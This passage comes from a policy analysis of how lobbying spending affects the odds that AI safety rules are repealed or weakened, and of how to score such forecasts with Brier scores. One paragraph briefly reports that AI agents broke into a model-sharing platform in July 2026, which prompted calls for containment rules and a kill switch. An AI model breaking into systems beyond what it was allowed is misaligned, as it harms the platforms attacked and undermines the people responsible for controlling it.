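An estimate may wrongly count all industry money as opposition when some companies support the rule. Anthropic, for example, endorsed SB 53. Suppose lobbying on a rule rises from $10 million to $20 million, but $4 million of the new money comes from a company that supports the rule. Opposition spending has then risen only to $16 million. With a 7% baseline and an odds ratio of 1.2 per doubling, Δ is about 0.85 points rather than 1.3, before counting any effect of the supporter's lobbying. The analyst should use public endorsements, letters to legislators and state lobbying reports that record positions to sort the money by each company's position on that rule, then redo the calculation.

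A rule can also stay on the books but lose much of its value, for example if its start date is delayed, its fines are lowered, it covers fewer companies or an official stops enforcing it. Weakening therefore needs its own estimate, separate from repeal. If the chance of serious weakening is 10% a year, it is 19% over two years, and an odds ratio of 1.2 adds 3 points to that. If weakening destroys 40% of the remaining value on average, those 3 points cause the same expected loss as a 1.2-point rise in the chance of repeal. An analyst who counted only repeal would miss about half of the expected loss.

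Results from Congress may not apply well to other governments. Colorado changed its AI law twice in nine months, while Congress rejected preemption twice in the second half of 2025. A state where one party holds both chambers and the governorship can move much faster than the US Senate. In the EU, the Commission normally has to propose a law before anyone can vote on it, so companies can lobby on the text long before there is a public bill. The EU also has no super PACs. If a government repeatedly changes rules that the model rated as safe, the analyst should replace the baseline with that government's own record, such as how often it has postponed contested laws, and widen the range of odds ratios. For Colorado, Butler and Miller's work on state legislatures is a better starting point than Kang's formula.

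Public attention can change faster than any of these inputs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). In September, Governor Hochul said New York might require an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November, California sued OpenAI over its cybersecurity incidents (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*).

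More attention doesn't guarantee new laws. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate, but a day earlier *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) had reported no consensus and continued opposition from Trump. The analyst can detect a shift from polls, the volume of news coverage and especially changes in the text of bills. The baseline should be revised first, since attention changes how many legislators want a reversal regardless of what companies spend. If the baseline falls from 7% to 3.5% and the odds ratio stays at 1.2, Δ falls from 1.3 to about 0.7 points. The effect of money may also shrink because voters are watching, but that is harder to estimate. If attention fades, the analyst has to reverse the adjustment.

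### Forecasts that could score the method

All the predictions above have the benefit of hindsight. A fairer test is to publish probabilities in advance, each with a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. Suitable questions include:

- Before January 1, 2028, will a federal law or court order stop New York from enforcing the RAISE Act's duty to report incidents?
- Before January 1, 2028, will Colorado postpone, repeal or replace its new AI law?
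- Before December 2, 2027, will the EU again delay its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems?
- Will Leading the Future's federal filings show more than $25 million in new donations for the first half of 2027?

The resolution rule has to cover ambiguous cases in advance. For the first question, it should specify whether a temporary court order counts, and whether Congress has stopped enforcement if it replaces New York's duty with an identical federal one. It should also name the official text that determines the answer and a person with no stake in the answer to read that text.

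Such forecasts are commonly graded with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If Congress ends its term without passing preemption, a forecast of 7% scores 0.07², or about 0.005, while the 58% forecast scores 0.34. One question isn't enough to tell which forecaster is better, so the analyst should average the scores over many questions and compare them with those of a simple baseline, such as giving every rule the same 5% chance each year.

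Following about 30 rules for a year would usually be enough to distinguish a 5% yearly risk from a 20% one, if their outcomes were independent. Distinguishing a 7% chance of repeal from the 8.3% that induced spending might produce would take more than 3,000 rules, even if the analyst knew the 7% exactly. Forecasts can therefore be used to test the baseline within a few years, but probably never to test Δ.

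Analysts can test some of the method's inputs early. Before a vote, they can predict how many legislators will support preemption, and after a new safety law passes, they can predict how much its opponents will spend. Forecasts that depend on spending need more care because groups choose strategically where to spend. Analysts should write down the expected chance of success before the spending figures come out, then check whether the figures improve the forecast.
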